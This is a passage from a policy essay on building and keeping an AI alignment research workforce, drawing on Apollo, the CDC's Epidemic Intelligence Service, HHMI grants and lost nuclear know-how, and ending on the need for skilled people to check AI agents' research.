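Their model shows why fast growth causes trouble even if nobody cuts the budget afterward. The number of researchers this year, *K*ₜ, equals the newcomers, *I*ₜ, plus everyone who stayed from last year:

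*K*ₜ = *I*ₜ + (1 − *δ*)*K*ₜ₋₁

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5 percent leave each year, so it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To double in five years, it must grow by 200 researchers a year, which takes 250 newcomers in the first year and 290 in the fifth. Once it stops growing, it needs only 100 a year, and about two-thirds of the training places disappear. If the field doubled evenly over twenty years instead, it would never need more than about 150 newcomers a year.

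Freeman and Van Reenen also assume that disruption grows faster than the number of people a field adds each year. If it grows with the square of that number, doubling the field in five years causes four times as much total disruption as doubling it in twenty.

An alignment program facing a three-year deadline can't spread its hiring over twenty years, but it can plan for what happens to its researchers afterward. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest putting part of each grant into a reserve that supports researchers when spending levels off. The program could similarly promise its recruits two years of support after it closes. They also recommend favoring younger scientists over equally able older ones, because the young have more years to use what they learn. That advantage mostly disappears if the work must be finished in three years.

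### How Apollo lost its workforce

NASA's workforce shrank along with its budget. Roughly half of the 400,000 jobs at Apollo's peak had gone by the first Moon landing.

The cuts hit NASA's contractors harder than its own staff. NASA itself employed about 36,000 people at its peak in 1967 and still had about 25,000, or about 70 percent, in the mid-1970s. Its contractors employed about 375,000 people in 1965 but only around 100,000, little more than a quarter, by the mid-1970s. Part of this difference arose because the contractors had been building rockets that NASA no longer needed, not because NASA was a permanent agency.

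NASA had trouble keeping its younger staff too. Federal layoff rules protect people with longer service, so an agency that has just hired many young engineers can lose a lot of them when its budget falls. An alignment institute that expanded during a period of alarm could likewise keep its administrators and founding researchers but lose the people who knew the newest models best.

### Training disease detectives

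The CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) shows how a permanent agency can train its own experts. Its officers, mostly doctors, veterinarians, nurses and scientists, serve for two years. *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles* (Winquist et al., 2022) describes their training. Officers take a course of about four weeks, then join a CDC team or a state or local health department, where they investigate outbreaks, evaluate surveillance systems and present their own research. Many of their supervisors are former officers.

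So and colleagues identified 353 people who had held any of five kinds of leadership position in public health, mostly between 2000 and 2016. Of these, 185 were former EIS officers, including 29 of 50 directors of the CDC's centers and 61 of 175 state epidemiologists. Most of the researchers worked at the CDC. Because they started with leaders rather than trainees, the study can't show what share of officers become leaders, or how many would have become leaders without the program.

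CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026) reports that about 90 percent of the program's graduates continue in public health, though not necessarily at the CDC. Among international officers from the classes of 2009 to 2017 who took jobs at the agency, the median stay was 5.2 years, including the two years of training. The CDC gets several years of skilled work from these officers, and other health departments may benefit from their training later.

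The program has become much smaller. The table combines figures from the latest update and CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2023 Annual Update*.

| Class | Applicants | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 306 | 86 |
| 2024 | 316 | 50 |
| 2025 | 340 | 47 |
| 2026 | 274 | 40 |

Most of the decline came with the class of 2024, which the CDC selected before the Trump administration's cuts. But the program was threatened several times in 2025. Early in the year, officers heard that they would be fired, then apparently kept their jobs, according to CBS News' *CDC's "disease detectives" apparently spared in DOGE cuts at health agencies*. A federal hiring freeze then threatened the next class until the health department granted an exemption. In October, the administration laid off EIS officers but quickly reinstated them, along with other CDC employees, as Swenson and Aleccia (2025) reported in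 *Hundreds of CDC ‘disease detectives’ fired—then reinstated—in mass layoffs*.

A similar fellowship for laboratory scientists did worse. At least 16 of its 24 fellows lost their jobs in February 2025, according to two of the dismissed scientists quoted in KFF Health News' *CDC Firings Undermine Public Health Work Far Beyond Washington*.

Fellowship graduates were also vulnerable to dismissal after they got permanent jobs. CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program* reports that many of the CDC's dismissed probationary workers had recently come from fellowships. New federal employees have less protection against dismissal, so the agency lost people just as it finished training them. An alignment institute could keep more of its training from being wasted by helping graduates find work elsewhere in the field. The CDC already places many trainees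 outside the agency. In the class of 2025, 26 of 47 officers went to state and local health departments or other partners, compared with about 30 of 86 in the class of 2023.

### Long grants and short ones

Researchers may also take different risks depending on how long they can count on support. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit, typically appoints scientists for five years and renews them at least once. They can change projects, and if HHMI drops them, it reduces their funding over two years. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project, and NIH's reviewers are less forgiving of failure than HHMI's.

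In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared the two systems. They started with 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They dropped anyone without a good match in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed.

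HHMI appointments increased the number of papers by an estimated 39 percent. The increase was 55 percent for papers among the most-cited 5 percent in their year, and 96 percent for the top 1 percent. HHMI scientists also had 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. One would expect more successes and more failures if the scientists were taking greater risks.

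The effect on training may matter as much for a young field. HHMI scientists each trained an average of 1.13 people who later won one of the early-career prizes, compared with 0.23 in the full comparison group. Some of this difference probably arose because the best students chose HHMI laboratories.

Azoulay and colleagues could not assign scientists to HHMI at random, and HHMI may have picked people who were about to do unusually good work. HHMI also gave its scientists generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. The research blog Nintil suspects that the effect is too large to be true and doubts that HHMI's approach would work as well for a much larger group.

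If the results apply to alignment, they favor long appointments only when there is enough time for the benefits to appear. The two groups' output began to diverge only four to five years after the HHMI appointments, by which time a three-year crash program would be over.

Long appointments do not require permanent jobs. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute dropped 15.5 percent of its scientists after their first term, and after the second it dropped 28 percent of those who remained. A temporary program could offer five-year appointments if its funder set the money aside. Researchers at a permanent institute could still have little job security if their contracts were renewed only a year at a time.

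### Skills that people can't write down

An organization that loses its people may also lose tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to put into manuals. For a 1995 paper on nuclear weapons design, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American designers, who told them that computer models were not enough. A designer also had to judge which simplifications in a model were safe, and learned to do so by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test results.

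MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how long other countries took to build a bomb. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies at Los Alamos but did not test a copy of the American plutonium bomb until August 1949. Britain took more than five years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test, even though British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. A lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of these delays, because both countries also had to produce plutonium. Still, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working for long enough, their successors would have to reinvent part of the skill.

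The United States later lost a skill of this kind. Around 2000 the government decided to refurbish an old warhead that contained Fogbank, a secret material that workers at Oak Ridge had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process remained and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the process but could not at first make usable material. They eventually found that it had depended on an impurity, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even careful records might not have mentioned it.

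Oak Ridge had operated continuously since the Manhattan Project, but it still lost the skill because nobody there was using it. An alignment institute would therefore have to keep its researchers doing experiments during quiet periods, not just employed.

It is uncertain how much alignment skill is of this kind. Some clearly is, such as noticing that a result looks too good or deciding which strange behavior deserves another month of work. The AI agents that wrote two rejected research papers did all the engineering but lacked this sort of judgment. Other skills, such as knowing how to get one particular model to reveal a hidden tendency, go out of date quickly.

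Breaking up a team does less harm when the field is changing rapidly, because some of what its members know would soon have been useless anyway. But rapid change also makes the team harder to rebuild, since a group that reunited after four years would need time to catch up on several generations of models. Funders could estimate the effect of time away by asking researchers who had been gone for two years to audit a model with planted faults, then comparing their results with those of researchers who had stayed.

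### The alignment field in 2026

The field is small for what crash-program advocates want it to do. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on nontechnical work, including governance. The technical group includes people who do not work on alignment in the strict sense, and the count probably misses some academics. He estimated that technical staff had been growing by about 21 percent a year. At that rate, the group would take almost 20 years to reach 25,000, the low end of what Byrd's target implies.

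Fellowships bring in many of the newcomers. MATS, one of the largest, pairs fellows with experienced researchers and planned to take 120 people in the summer of 2026. The incoming EIS class is a third that size, but its program lasts two years, while the basic MATS program lasts about 12 weeks. The EIS class will therefore receive almost three times as much training in total, not counting the extensions that many MATS fellows get. MATS says about 80 percent of its earlier alumni work on AI safety.

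Unlike the CDC's EIS program, MATS is not part of a large agency that can hire its graduates. Frontier developers have filled part of this gap with their own programs. Anthropic has said more than 40 percent of its first group of fellows joined the company full time. This keeps people in the field, but a public institute that paid for such training might be preparing staff for the companies it was supposed to check.

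Pay makes that more likely. UK AISI has advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, or up to about $195,000. Ordinary federal pay rules limit career staff at the American testing center to a little under $200,000. Frontier developers have advertised alignment jobs at more than $300,000 before shares, which can be worth far more than the salary. In late 2025 OpenAI offered $555,000 plus shares for a new head of preparedness, the executive in charge of planning for severe risks.

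The lower pay has not stopped UK AISI from recruiting respected researchers. Some people accept less money to influence policy or to work on models from several companies. Government jobs can also offer security, but the American center has been too unstable to promise it. The larger budget IFP wants would let the center hire more people without changing the pay limit.

Congress could exempt a crash program from that limit. A thousand researchers at $500,000 each would cost $500 million a year, which is affordable for a program of the size many advocates propose. But there aren't a thousand experienced alignment researchers available to hire. Freeman and Van Reenen note that when the supply of scientists can't grow quickly, extra spending raises their wages instead of producing more research. A crash program might mostly hire people away from companies and institutes where they already do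 alignment work.

Losing staff also hurts an organization more than it hurts the field. Jan Leike left OpenAI's Superalignment team and soon joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research, so the field kept the experience that OpenAI lost. Closing a crash program would do much less damage if other organizations were ready to hire its staff for similar work.

### Who will check the AI's work?

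AI systems that do research reduce the need for people to write code and run routine experiments. Agents have already found training methods that beat human proposals on several known alignment faults. If agents keep improving, a program might need far fewer new researchers than Byrd calculated.

AI agents also produce results that somebody has to check. Suppose agents produce 100,000 substantial results a year, and a researcher can examine 50. Even if all 600 technical safety researchers did nothing else, they could check only 30,000. They could check a random sample to estimate how often the agents were wrong, but most of the individual errors would remain. AI reviewers could help, but they might miss the same errors.

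For now, automated research makes skilled judgment more valuable and routine labor less valuable. This creates a training problem, because researchers usually develop judgment by doing routine work. Epidemic Intelligence Service officers, for example, learn to recognize unusual outbreaks by investigating ordinary ones. If AI agents run all the ordinary alignment experiments, newcomers may never learn to tell when one has gone wrong.

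A standing institution could pay trainees to repeat some of the agents' experiments. That would look inefficient in any one year, but it would provide an independent check and train people to judge harder results later. A three-year crash program has little reason to train someone who will need five years to become a good reviewer. It would depend on the few hundred people who already have the skill and would have to take many of them away from their own research.
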